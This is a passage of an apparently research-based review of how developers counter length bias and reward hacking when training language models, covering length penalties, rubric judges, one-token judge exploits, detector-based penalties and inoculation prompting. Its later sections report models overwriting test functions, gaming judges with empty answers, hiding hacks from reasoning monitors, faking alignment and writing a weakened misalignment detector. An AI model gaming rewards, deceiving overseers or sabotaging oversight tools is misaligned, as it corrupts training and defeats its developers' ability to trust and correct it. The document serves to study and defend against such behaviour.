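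In Li and colleagues' tests, additive penalties of every strength they tried cut length quickly but damaged performance. With Qwen3-8B, GR3 avoided the doubling in length and still scored slightly higher than plain GRPO on a chat benchmark, 92.8 against 90.6. On a second chat benchmark, plain GRPO lowered the smaller Qwen3-4B's score from 40.1 to 33.9, while GR3 raised it to 44.1. Li and colleagues suggest that shorter answers concentrate the training signal on the words that matter. GR3 did not improve every score, however. On one set of programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.6 with GR3 and 42.4 with plain GRPO, though it used about 30% fewer tokens with GR3.

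GR3 can still reverse the reward model's ranking. An answer scored 0.9 at twice the average length ends at 0.54, below the 0.60 for an answer scored 0.7 at half the average length. Li and colleagues limit the problem by running a short calibration and picking the largest α that almost never causes training to discourage a typical top-scoring answer. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) states a stricter rule in its title, that quality alone should decide whether training makes an answer more or less likely, and length should affect only the size of the change. This rule still carries over the reward model's mistakes about quality, including any it makes because an answer is long.

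Miao and colleagues object to KL and length penalties because both restrict what the model can write and ignore what happens inside it during reward hacking. They measured how much the total size of the signals drops between entering and leaving a model's final layer. This drop, which they call energy loss, grew during reinforcement learning, and it grew most in answers that GPT-4 flagged as reward hacking. They then subtracted a penalty from the reward for changes in energy loss. In tests of Llama 3 8B on general prompts, GPT-4 preferred the model trained this way in 51% of comparisons with a model trained using a KL penalty, and preferred the KL-penalty model in 20%. Against a length penalty, the figures were 58% and 16%. The method may well detect exploits that a length penalty misses, but it also deducts from the reward model's score without repairing the reward model.

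### Penalties that save computing time

In 2025 and 2026, many length penalties were meant to make models faster and cheaper to run, rather than to correct raters' bias toward long answers. When a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right, a long answer earns no more reward than a short one, so there is no such bias to correct. Models trained this way still write long chains of thought because more reasoning often helps them reach the right answer, and a developer may accept some loss of accuracy to shorten them. A penalty used for this purpose doesn't patch a faulty reward, so its presence in a technical report isn't evidence that the developer ignored a root cause.

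Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 (2025) is an early example of a model trained with a length penalty. According to *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, the formula compares each answer's length with those of the shortest and longest answers to the same question. If those are 1,000 and 5,000 tokens long, a correct answer gains 0.5 at 1,000 tokens, gains 0.25 at 2,000 and loses 0.5 at 5,000. A wrong answer loses the same amount for being long but gains nothing for being short, which reduces the incentive to give up early. Li and colleagues tried the formula on a small model and training collapsed. Moonshot trained Kimi k1.5 with it, so the failure may have come more from their set-up than from the formula.

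DAPO, another training method from 2025, penalizes only answers close to the maximum length. If the limit were 20,000 tokens and the buffer 4,000, an answer would lose nothing up to 16,000 tokens, half a point at 18,000 and a full point at 20,000. Under an abrupt cutoff, a sound argument one token over the limit would score as badly as nonsense. Zhao and colleagues list this kind of reward noise among the problems DAPO was designed to solve. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses the same buffer but weakens the penalty on hard problems to allow longer reasoning. Answers cut off at the limit still receive the full penalty.

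Such adjustments matter because a uniform limit lowers performance most on hard problems. When Li and colleagues tested a 4,000-token limit on a small reasoning model, the model used a quarter of the tokens on a standard set of mathematics problems, and its score fell only from 87.2 to 86.5. On harder competition problems, its score fell from 41.0 to 32.5. A developer that checked only the easier test would conclude that the limit saved tokens with almost no loss in performance.

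Researchers disagree about whether using fewer tokens always reduces accuracy. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) reports that length penalties inevitably reduce it, and that stronger ones make it fall faster. Early in training, shorter answers were more often correct. That link weakened as training went on, but the penalty still favored shorter answers. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports better results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Training with rewards for the final answer and for individual steps gave an average accuracy of 45.7% with 6,613 tokens. Adding an adaptive penalty on individual steps gave 46.5% with 4,367. A fixed penalty per step cut the length to 2,930 tokens, but accuracy fell to 42.7%. The loss of accuracy seems to depend heavily on how well the penalty separates useful reasoning from waste.

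DeepSeek has gone furthest in treating length as a product choice. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes three modes, from quick replies to maximum effort, trained with different length penalties and context limits. The maximum-effort mode also gets a special instruction at the start of its system prompt. Users with hard problems can pay for the extra tokens, while others get faster answers.

Developers also accept small losses for reasons other than cost. While training R1, DeepSeek found that the model mixed languages in its reasoning, so it added a reward for keeping to one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a test of this reward on a smaller model. The mixing grew steadily worse without the reward. When it was added, the language stayed consistent and mathematics scores held up, but coding scores dropped slightly. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people find the result more readable. This case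 is hard to classify as a patch or a repair. The mixing comes back when the developer removes the reward, as it would with a patch. But the original reward had left out something the developer wanted, and the new one supplies it.

The R1 report also helps estimate the cost of such changes. Training R1 took $82,000 of computing at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, not counting an experimental predecessor and data preparation. Runs on newer and larger models may cost far more. But at R1's scale, staff time and delay probably deter developers from retraining more than the computing bill does.

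Rewarding good form can also lead to new exploits. Zhipu trained GLM-5 to make presentation slides, using a reward based on their structure and appearance. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that the model learned to cut off content that was too long and to manipulate the spacing excessively. Presumably the reward measured a slide's appearance more reliably than the completeness of its content. Even so, human evaluators preferred the finished model's slides to its predecessor's 67.5% of the time.

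### Length problems in the training code

Some changes in length come from the training algorithm rather than from raters or reward models. The original version of GRPO divides each answer's total contribution to the update by the number of tokens in that answer, so it penalizes long mistakes less per token than short ones. If two wrong answers each deserve a penalty of 1, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, each token in the short answer receives a penalty of 0.01 and each token in the long one receives 0.001. For correct answers, the same division favors short ones, so mainly the wrong answers grow longer.

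The repair is to divide every answer's total by the same constant instead of by its own length. Each token in either wrong answer then receives the same penalty. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) traces both the discovery of this bias and the fix to a variant called Dr. GRPO. The change is as easy to make as adding a length penalty, since it takes a line or two of code and needs no new comparisons, graders or raters. Unlike a length penalty, it removes the cause and doesn't discourage long correct reasoning. It can't remove growth in length that comes from a biased reward model or from useful reasoning, so a developer may still need other remedies.

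DeepSeek found a fault that works in the opposite direction. Its computing cluster can interrupt any task to make room for a more urgent one. If the system then restarts unfinished answers from scratch, short answers are more likely to finish. For example, if the chance of interruption were 10% for every 1,000 tokens, a 1,000-token answer would finish at the first attempt 90% of the time and a 10,000-token answer only 35% of the time. Training would then include too many short answers and make the model terser than the reward alone would. DeepSeek-V4's system instead records every token as the model writes it and resumes where it stopped. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, restarting with the same random numbers could also have removed the bias, but only by computing the lost text again. The thorough repair also took less computation, so the company had no reason to choose a weaker one.

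These two faults, the averaging and the restarts, would distort length even if the score were perfect, so they don't fit a common explanation of length bias. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey of more than 250 papers, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) conclude that length bias and several other biases all result from one tension between optimizing an imperfect score and wanting real quality. That explanation does fit the reward models that Stiennon, Singhal and Zhao and their colleagues studied.

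A developer who sees answers getting longer can't tell from that alone which of these causes is responsible. A length penalty would bring the average down whatever the cause, but it would also remove the most visible sign that the code needed checking. Comparing the lengths of right and wrong answers would be an easy first test for the averaging fault, which lengthens mainly the wrong ones.

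## Technical reports: judge prompts compared with better data and oversight

A developer can have a language model score answers against written criteria to catch faults that a simple program can't detect, such as flattering or lecturing the user. Changing the reward then takes little more than rewriting a sentence, which makes quick fixes tempting. The same ease of editing can also make a real repair easy if the criteria themselves caused the problem.

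### From written criteria to a reward

The developer starts with a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring an answer, and makes each criterion narrow enough for a yes or a no. During reinforcement learning, the judge model receives the user's request, the new answer, a criterion and instructions on how to reply. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) includes a judge prompt for agents. The judge reads a record of what the agent did and replies "satisfied", "violated" or "not_applicable". It must give a one-sentence reason and, for a violation, quote the offending step exactly. It must also not guess whether the agent succeeded in the end, presumably so that a good result doesn't excuse bad conduct.

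A program then turns the verdicts into numbers and adds them to any other scores:

total reward = r + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Here r is the ordinary reward model's score, each p is the judge's probability that a criterion holds, and each w is a weight that can be negative. The table applies the formula to a request the model should refuse, using invented numbers. The weights are 3 for refusing and −1.5 for being judgmental.

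| Answer | Reward model's score | Probability that it refuses | Probability that it is judgmental | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 3.4 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| Harmful instructions | 1.4 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.4 |

The reward model in this example measures only helpfulness, so on its own it would have ranked the harmful instructions first.

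Suppose the developer decides that refusals should also be short. With a rubric, the developer adds a criterion, checks the judge's verdicts on a few hundred labeled answers and adjusts the weights. With human ratings, the developer has to rewrite the raters' instructions, collect new comparisons and train a new reward model on them. Both methods then require another round of reinforcement learning, so the rubric saves time on labeling but not on that training.

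### Early reasons for replacing human labels

Speed was one of the original reasons for using AI feedback. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes training a model to be less harmful with a short list of written principles and no human labels for harm. It gives four motives for the method, one of which was to avoid collecting new labels whenever the objective changed. The others were to learn how AI systems could help supervise other AI systems, to make models less evasive, and to make the rules behind their behavior easier to see.

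In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI wrote that human safety data is expensive and slow to collect, and goes out of date when a company revises its guidelines. Raters also fill gaps in their instructions with their own preferences. In one experiment, some raters favored answers that gave users at risk of self-harm a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped anyone in another country. Correcting such a preference often means relabeling the data.

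They also thought that a principle such as choosing the less harmful answer left the judge too much discretion. Their method breaks a policy into statements like "contains a short apology" and "contains judgmental language", and a language model estimates the probability that each is true. The researchers labeled 518 answers by hand to tune the judge prompts. They then generated good and bad answers to about 6,700 prompts and fitted the weights so that the total reward ranked the answers correctly. The fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are only about 20 weights for each type of response.

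The method needed a capable judge. Averaged over all the statements, verdicts matched the hand labels 94% of the time for the largest model, 75% for the next largest and 44% for the smallest.

The team compared three large models. One was trained only on helpfulness data, one on that data plus human safety ratings, and one on that data plus the rules. Researchers judged the answers without knowing which model had written each one.

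| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests answered | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained with rules struck the best balance between avoiding harmful answers and avoiding needless refusals, but the one trained on human ratings was the safest. On unsafe prompts taken from public chat logs, an automated check found disallowed content in about 4% of the rule-trained model's answers and 0.2% of the other model's. The combined score treats a needless refusal and a harmful answer as about equally bad, but a developer worried about rare but serious harm might consider the harmful answer worse.

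The first version of the human-ratings model refused every safe request in the evaluation set. Mu and colleagues traced this to their own instructions. They had asked raters for varied answers without saying that some answers to safe requests should be bad refusals, so the reward model's training data contained few needless refusals with low ratings. They repaired the data by replacing one weaker answer to each safe request with a refusal from a list of about 50. This was a root-cause repair, and it needed no new ratings. Finding the fault took more resources than fixing it, because it showed up only after a full round of reinforcement learning.

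The rules can be a patch or a repair. The team also added them to a reward model trained on the human safety ratings, and needless refusals by a medium-sized model fell by about 16 percentage points. This was a patch, because that reward model still favored refusals and the rules outweighed it, much as a length penalty outweighs a bias toward long answers. When a company changes its policy, however, the old criterion is wrong, and rewriting it is a repair because it removes the source of the error.

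Cost and speed clearly influenced OpenAI's choice of method, and the cheaper method did better on the company's main measure. A preference for cheap fixes therefore doesn't always lead to worse ones. But Mu and colleagues say their approach suits behavior that is easy to state as rules and would be harder to apply to something like essay quality. They also warn that moving judgments from people to models reduces human supervision and can magnify a model's biases.

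### Kimi K2's rules against flattery and self-praise

Moonshot used a rubric for subjective tasks, such as creative writing and open-ended questions, when it trained Kimi K2, an open model released in July 2025. K2 compared pairs of its own answers and picked the better one. It applied broad criteria such as clarity and objectivity, criteria that people had written for particular instructions, and a few strict rules meant to stop reward hacking.

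One strict rule forbids opening with a compliment to the user or the question, such as "Good question!" Such openings most likely come from a judge, or the preference data behind it, that scores flattering answers higher. The rule bans the openings but leaves that preference in place, so a model could still earn the reward by putting the compliment in its second sentence or by agreeing with a user who is wrong. Moonshot's broader criterion on objectivity covers some of these variants, since it discourages unwarranted flattery anywhere in an answer. But the same judge applies both the rule and the criterion, and a judge that favors flattery in its scoring may not classify the subtler kinds as unwarranted.

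Another strict rule forbids sentences explaining why the answer is good or how well it meets the request. Such sentences raise an answer's score only if the judge treats them as evidence of quality. Telling the judge to mark them down comes closer to fixing the cause than the ban on compliments does, because the weakness is in how the judge evaluates answers. But it doesn't make the judge better at recognizing a good answer. A model could learn to imply thoroughness through headings or a confident summary, which the rule doesn't mention.

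Moonshot also tried to improve the judge itself by updating it throughout training with results from problems whose answers a program can check. It hoped that better judgment on those problems would carry over to subjective tasks. If it does, the updates repair the source of the reward. Moonshot published no comparison with a model trained without the two bans or without the updates, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

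Moonshot warned that, as a side effect, the rubric may lead K2 to overstate its certainty. The company said the strict rules also penalize hedges such as "I might be wrong", and the broad criteria favor a single clear answer when the user asks for a recommendation. The length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues tested had a similar side effect. Overconfidence matters for a model like K2, which correctly answered only 31% of the hard factual questions in the SimpleQA test.

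Suppose such a penalty takes 0.1 points off any hedged answer, and a correct answer earns 1 point. A model that is 60% sure of its answer averages 0.6 points if it sounds certain and 0.5 if it expresses doubt, so it learns never to express doubt. A different scoring rule could reward the model for stating its uncertainty accurately. If the model states a probability p and receives 1 − (1 − p)² when it is right and 1 − p² when it is wrong, stating 60% earns an average of 0.76, while claiming certainty earns 0.60. This rule works only on questions with known answers, and the rubric was for questions without them. Moonshot said that future versions may handle uncertainty more finely. That is consistent with a plan to patch first and repair later, but also with the lack of a good method for open-ended questions.

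K2's second weakness as a judge was that it scored its own work. Pan and colleagues note that AI feedback suffers from self-preference, meaning that models tend to favor their own answers. K2 compared only its own answers, but this bias could still lead it to favor whichever answer sounded most like its usual style, and reinforcement learning would then strengthen that style.

More recent systems edit rubrics automatically. *AMARIS* (2026) uses a language model to check answers during training for signs of reward hacking, including sycophancy, padding and stuffing an answer with the rubric's keywords. The model then decides whether the rubric needs a "Patch", to fix errors or exploits, or an "Upgrade", to raise the standard. Both change only the rubric, so a fault in the training tasks or the judge could lead to repeated patches.

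*Reward Engine* (2026) treats a reward more like ordinary software. The system tests each reward against counterexamples before anyone uses it. A proposed repair must also pass the cases collected from earlier faults, and the reward then stays frozen while in use. These tests would catch an edit that brings back an old problem, one of the main risks of undocumented prompts, but they can't catch an exploit that nobody has yet turned into a test case.

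### Judges that reward empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a judge's weakness when a training run collapsed. They were training a model to solve problems, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each solution with a reference answer and output yes or no. Partway through, the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It had learned to write only an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept marking these correct.

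The researchers then gave several judges ten empty responses, among them a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution" in four languages. The table shows how often each judge accepted them on a benchmark of questions from many subjects.

| Judge | Average over ten empty responses | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
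| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

An error of this kind can take over training because the exploit only has to earn more reward than trying to solve the problem. Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Solution" 69% of the time, so a model that solves half of its problems would earn more on average by writing that single word. With a judge that accepts it 1% of the time, the word would earn more only on problems the model almost never solves. Error rates also varied with the questions. GPT-4o accepted answers made up only of punctuation as much as 35% of the time on one of the five benchmarks. All these judges are now more than a year old, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

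Asking the judge to reason step by step, or taking a majority vote over several of its verdicts, did not reliably help and sometimes made things worse. Leaving the question out of the judge prompt, so that the judge saw only the reference answer and the response, helped substantially and takes very little effort.

The team also retrained the judge. They took 20,000 questions from an existing training set of 160,000 examples, had GPT-4o-mini write solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labeled it as wrong. A typical first sentence is a statement that solving the problem requires finding some quantity. The retrained judges accepted almost none of the ten test responses on any benchmark, even though none of those responses was in the new data. They still agreed closely with human graders on real answers.

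Much of the improvement came from the original 160,000 examples. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on those alone accepted the empty responses 0.1% of the time on the many-subject benchmark. But on a harder set of reasoning questions, it accepted a colon as an answer 11.0% of the time, and the additional examples reduced that to 2.9%.

This repaired the reward source, and it also worked on variants absent from the training data. It took little labor because every new example had the same label, so nobody had to check them one by one. Zhao, Liu and colleagues studied only the openings of answers and left empty phrases at the end, such as a claim to have checked the result, for others to study. Those phrases resemble the self-praise that Moonshot banned.

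Judges that compare two answers can also be swayed by the order in which they see them. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) reports that swapping two options changes many models' answers. It therefore tests models on each question in both orders and gives credit only if both answers are right. A judge that guesses at random each time would get credit on a quarter of the questions, and one that always picks the first option would get none.

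### When experts are the standard

Some tasks that developers want to train models on have no reference answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell a good proposal for AI safety research from a weaker one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them. On the final set of 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Almost all the models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were within two standard deviations of chance. With so few pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

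Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. But if these experts are right about what makes a good research proposal, a developer that used any of the tested models to reward good proposals would mostly be training on noise.

The result depends partly on how the pairs were made. Fable 5 matched the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those are among the 92, it matched them on only about four of the other 18, in which both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that on such pairs the models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question. A better judge prompt might partly correct this, though 18 pairs are too few to be sure.

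The comparison also favored the humans because researchers scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, while the models had no such discussion. In an online exchange about *TASTE*, its creators accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. They had left out this qualification because each label took only two people, each working for less than an hour.

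Those discussions give an idea of what better human data requires. Before discussion, researchers agreed with their colleagues 53% of the time, barely more than chance, so a company that collected only quick expert ratings would have paid for nearly random labels. After discussion, agreement was 68% among judgments they felt strongly about, and keeping only pairs with a clear score gap raised it to 77%. Some early disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread a proposal.

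Collecting more human comparisons is therefore not guaranteed to fix the problem. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares how often people preferred each model's answers to medical questions with how it did on safety criteria. Some of the most preferred models had substantial rates of safety failures, and some much safer models ranked considerably lower in preference. The models were not all tested on the same cases, so the exact ranking is unreliable. Still, if the problem is that people prefer answers that look good, collecting more of their preferences will reproduce it.

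### What developers disclose about the costlier work

Developers have published a fair amount about the scale of their human data, particularly in earlier years. Meta collected more than a million comparisons from human raters for Llama 2 in 2023. For Llama 3, a year later, it reported the share of comparisons in each subject area but no total. Meta also reported cleaning the Llama 3 training data by removing answers with too many emojis or exclamation marks and limiting the share of answers with overused phrases such as "I'm sorry". Moonshot told a judge model to penalize an annoying opening, whereas Meta reduced the number of training examples with one. Cleaning of this kind takes little more than a search for the phrases, so in this case too the deeper change need not have taken much more work than the judge prompt.

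Better oversight can also mean helping the raters. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model, CriticGPT, to point out bugs to people reviewing code. People working with it wrote fuller critiques than people working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model did alone. Many bad rewards arise because raters miss mistakes, and this kind of help addresses that cause. But the company has to build and maintain another model and still pay the raters.

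Training environments need engineering as well as labels. For K2, Moonshot gathered more than 3,000 real software tools and generated over 20,000 artificial ones, then built tasks around them, each with its own rubric. For programming, it used real code changes and issues from GitHub with automated tests, on a system that could run over 10,000 isolated environments at once. Moonshot, which banned "Good question!" with a one-line rule, was therefore also investing heavily in better tasks and graders. It may have concentrated that effort on tasks whose results a program can check and relied on rules for the rest.

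The prices are mostly missing.

| Work | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rule-based rewards | 518 answers labeled by hand; about 6,700 prompts | Cost of the human ratings they replaced; staff time for tuning prompts |
| Meta's comparisons for Llama 2 | More than a million | What Meta paid for them; how many it discarded |
| Moonshot's environments for Kimi K2 | Numbers of tools and of simultaneous environments | Engineering time; cost of building and running them |
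| Expert labels in *TASTE* | Two people, under an hour each, per label | Researchers' pay; cost per pair kept |
| DeepSeek's training of R1 | $82,000 of computing | Staff time; data preparation |

Mu and colleagues base their argument partly on cost, but even they don't give a price for human safety data or the hours either method took. They say correcting a mistake is generally much faster with rules. That is plausible, since raters need weekly audits and revised instructions, but the judge prompts also went through several rounds of testing and correction.

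Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether a company that chose a patch was saving a little money or a lot. Suppose a developer could repair the padding in the earlier invented example by collecting 50,000 new comparisons. At $2 each, they would cost $100,000, well below the $320,000 that a year of patching cost. At $20 each, which is plausible if the raters are doctors or programmers, they would cost $1 million. The break-even price is $6.40 per comparison, before counting retraining and delay, and the public record doesn't show whether real developers would pay more or less than that.

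## Controlled experiments on ways to stop reward hacking

A developer that patches a fault seldom learns how well a root-cause repair would have worked. Researchers can test this by building a training task with a known flaw and training the same model on it many times, changing only the remedy. Such experiments can show how much a company gave up by choosing a patch, though not why it chose one.

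### Penalizing or discarding detected hacks

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, introduced two flawed tasks for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In the coding task, the model earns a reward when its programs pass a set of tests, but it can overwrite the function that runs the tests. In the medical task, it answers patients' questions, some of which suggest a wrong diagnosis. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer that agrees with the patient earns half a point, as it might if the judge favored flattery.

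The main baseline was the same model trained on a version of the task without the flaw, which is what a root-cause repair would produce. The best remedies matched that model's performance with no significant increase in hacking.

The table gives results from a first round on the coding task, with three training runs per remedy. Because the researchers knew which answers were hacks, they could simulate a detector that was always right, or one that made random errors at a chosen rate.

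| Remedy | Hacking after training |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Flaw removed from the task | About 0% |
| Penalty, perfect detector | About 0% |
| Hacks discarded, perfect detector | 0.9% |
| Penalty, detector right 90% of the time | 15% on average, nearly all from one run |
| Penalty, detector that reads the model's internal activity (right 80% of the time) | 0% |
| Inoculation prompting | From low to almost total, depending on the run |

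Discarding hacks worked slightly less well than penalizing them, even when the detector made no mistakes. Some answers replaced the test function but also solved the problem. These didn't count as hacks, so they stayed in the training data, and the model replaced the function more and more often.

In a larger follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained the model ten times per condition and for twice as long. The results for real detectors were less encouraging. Most runs with a real detector still ended in hacking, whether the detector read the model's internal activity or was a language model judging the answers. Performance also ended far below that of the model trained without the flaw.

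The rewards in the coding task show how accurate a detector has to be. Code that compiles earns 0.5 points, passing the tests earns 3 more, and a detected hack loses 3. If the detector is right 90% of the time, a hack earns an average of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3, or 0.8 points. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3, minus 0.3 for false alarms, or 1.25 points. With this detector, honest attempts earn more than hacks only if the model succeeds more than 20% of the time, because at 20% both average 0.8 points.

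Easier problems reduced hacking. When the untrained model could solve 20% of the problems, every run without a detector ended in hacking. With an easier mix, of which it could solve 49%, the share fell to 60%. Wong and colleagues suggest that frequent correct answers give training something other than hacking to reinforce. Doubling the length of training on the easier mix made little difference, so the easier problems did not just delay hacking. However, the flaw was present in all these runs, and the model learned to exploit it in most of them.

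The arithmetic above assumes that a detector's errors are random, which is the easy case. A simulated detector with random errors that was right 70% of the time did at least as well as real detectors that had matched or exceeded that accuracy in advance tests. Real detectors' errors follow patterns, and reinforcement learning strengthens any answer that happens to fit one. A developer that chooses a detector by its accuracy in advance tests may therefore get much less protection than it expects. Penalizing what a model writes about hacking in its visible reasoning may also lead it to stop mentioning the hacks while still using them.

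Better design helped in the medical task, where Wong and colleagues made the detector more sensitive, added easier problems and used a more capable judge. Agreement with wrong diagnoses fell by about 23 percentage points, to the level of the task without the flaw, without reducing performance. In a third task, which rewarded biographies for the number of facts they contained, similar changes cut invention by 86 points with a judge but by only 9 with a detector that read internal activity. Wong and colleagues still write that better detection is no substitute for careful design of the training tasks.

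The coding and medical tasks would have needed only small repairs, such as protecting the test function from changes or no longer giving half a point for agreement. The researchers knew where the flaws were because they had put them there. A company with a large collection of tasks first has to find the flaws in its tasks, and finding them may cost far more than fixing them.

Detectors still require someone to know what counts as a hack. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compares remedies by the information they require. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, had learned to hack from its fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning began. Penalties and inoculation prompting both brought hacking below 20%. Real performance kept improving under penalties, but inoculation held it down early and it only partly recovered. A root-cause repair, filtering the hacks out of the fine-tuning data in a single pass, kept hacking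 near zero for the whole run and preserved performance.

### Permission to misbehave

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) write in *Inoculation Prompting* that improving the oversight that produces a bad reward can be "expensive or infeasible". Their method, inoculation prompting, therefore keeps the flawed training signal and changes the instructions to match it.

In one of their examples, the training prompt asks for a function that finds a number's smallest prime divisor and gives a single test, the number 10. The training answer is a function that always returns 2. A model trained on thousands of such answers learns to cheat on ordinary requests. With inoculation, each training prompt also asks for code that passes the given test and fails on everything else. The cheating answer now follows the instructions, so training puts less pressure on the model to change how it treats ordinary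 requests. After training, the developer drops the extra instruction.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2 7B entirely on answers of this kind. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct programs than before the training, presumably because it still learned to follow instructions and write valid code. The method also reduced a false pattern in restaurant ratings, flattery in mathematics and hostility in replies to Reddit posts.

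The effect of inoculation prompting could depend heavily on wording. In the mathematics experiment, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Developers can partly screen instructions in advance, because the instructions that most strongly provoked the bad behavior before training usually gave the best protection, though the correlation was noisy. Wichers and colleagues also note that the developer must know which behavior to name, that longer training sometimes weakened the effect, and that some inoculated models became more willing to follow harmful requests.

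All four of their experiments used supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers, permission to hack can also lead the model to find the hack sooner. That may explain the uneven results in the coding task, where the instruction that protected best also hurt performance most. The researchers who ran that test did not think their results contradicted the earlier work, which had also found large differences between instructions.

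### The wider effects of learning to cheat

The case for inoculation rests more on the other bad behavior that comes with hacking than on the hacking itself. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) tests whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tests becomes worse in other ways. The researchers taught a model about several cheats, either in its prompt or by training it on invented documents. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding tasks where the cheats worked.

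Once the model was cheating regularly, it also reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help with the study's code, it wrote a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. Ordinary safety training improved its behavior in chat, but the model still misbehaved in programming tasks.

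Three remedies worked: preventing the hacks, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting, which adds a line telling the model that hacking is acceptable, cut the wider misalignment by 75–90%, although the model still hacked more than 99% of the time. Forbidding hacks while the tasks still rewarded them delayed the hacking but left the model more misaligned, perhaps because every successful hack was now also an act of disobedience.

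Inoculation is clearly only a patch for the hacking, because the tasks still reward cheating and the model still cheats. Even when testers told the inoculated model not to cheat, it did so in almost half of cases. Inoculation is closer to a repair for the wider misalignment, which seems to arise because the model associates cheating with being untrustworthy in general. Permission to cheat weakens that association at the point where it would otherwise form. Inoculation would therefore help a company worried about sabotage a great deal, but it would do almost nothing for a customer whose coding agent fakes its test results.

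Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that honest solutions would fail. Models that learned to hack without permission became more misaligned. Models given permission to hack also did so, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that never hacked. Training on a loophole-free version of the tasks also kept misalignment low. The quick fix (giving permission) and the root-cause repair (removing the loopholes) therefore did about equally well on misalignment, but only the repair stopped the hacking.

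Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. The model then expressed that view in interviews and defended it in debates, so a developer who checked only its stated beliefs would have judged the treatment a success. After the model learned to hack, however, its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models with no inoculation.

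Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the 2025 study with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Their models learned to hack consistently, but wider misalignment appeared in only some tests. In one test, one model framed a human colleague for breaking financial rules 71% of the time, but most other tests gave low rates. According to Jose and Stastny, this replication found no measurable benefit from inoculation. Inoculation may have had little effect because most tests showed little misalignment to remove.

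Realistic hacks are harder to inoculate against. In an earlier experiment, Jose fine-tuned models on halfhearted solutions with a few extra lines that quietly made the tests pass. A short sentence permitting this behavior barely changed how often the models pretended to share their developers' aims. The misalignment disappeared only with a long instruction close to the one used to generate the training data. Jose argued that a short instruction doesn't describe a complicated behavior well enough to make clear what is permitted.

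Readers objected that the long instruction might have made the model learn less of everything, which the experiment didn't measure, and that instructions might work differently in supervised fine-tuning than in reinforcement learning. Jose's later work with Stastny gives the second objection some support, since a short instruction worked in reinforcement learning. But the hacks there were simple, such as copying the expected answers into the program. The cheats in Anthropic's 2025 study were also easy to describe, even though its tasks came from production. If realistic hacks need instructions this specific, the developer must study the fault closely before applying the patch, so the patch saves much less work.

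Ordinary tests can also overstate the benefit of inoculation. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful data with inoculation. The models passed the standard test questions but still gave misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the inoculation instruction in form, even if it meant the opposite. The effect was weaker but still present when the model itself generated the training answers, as in reinforcement learning.

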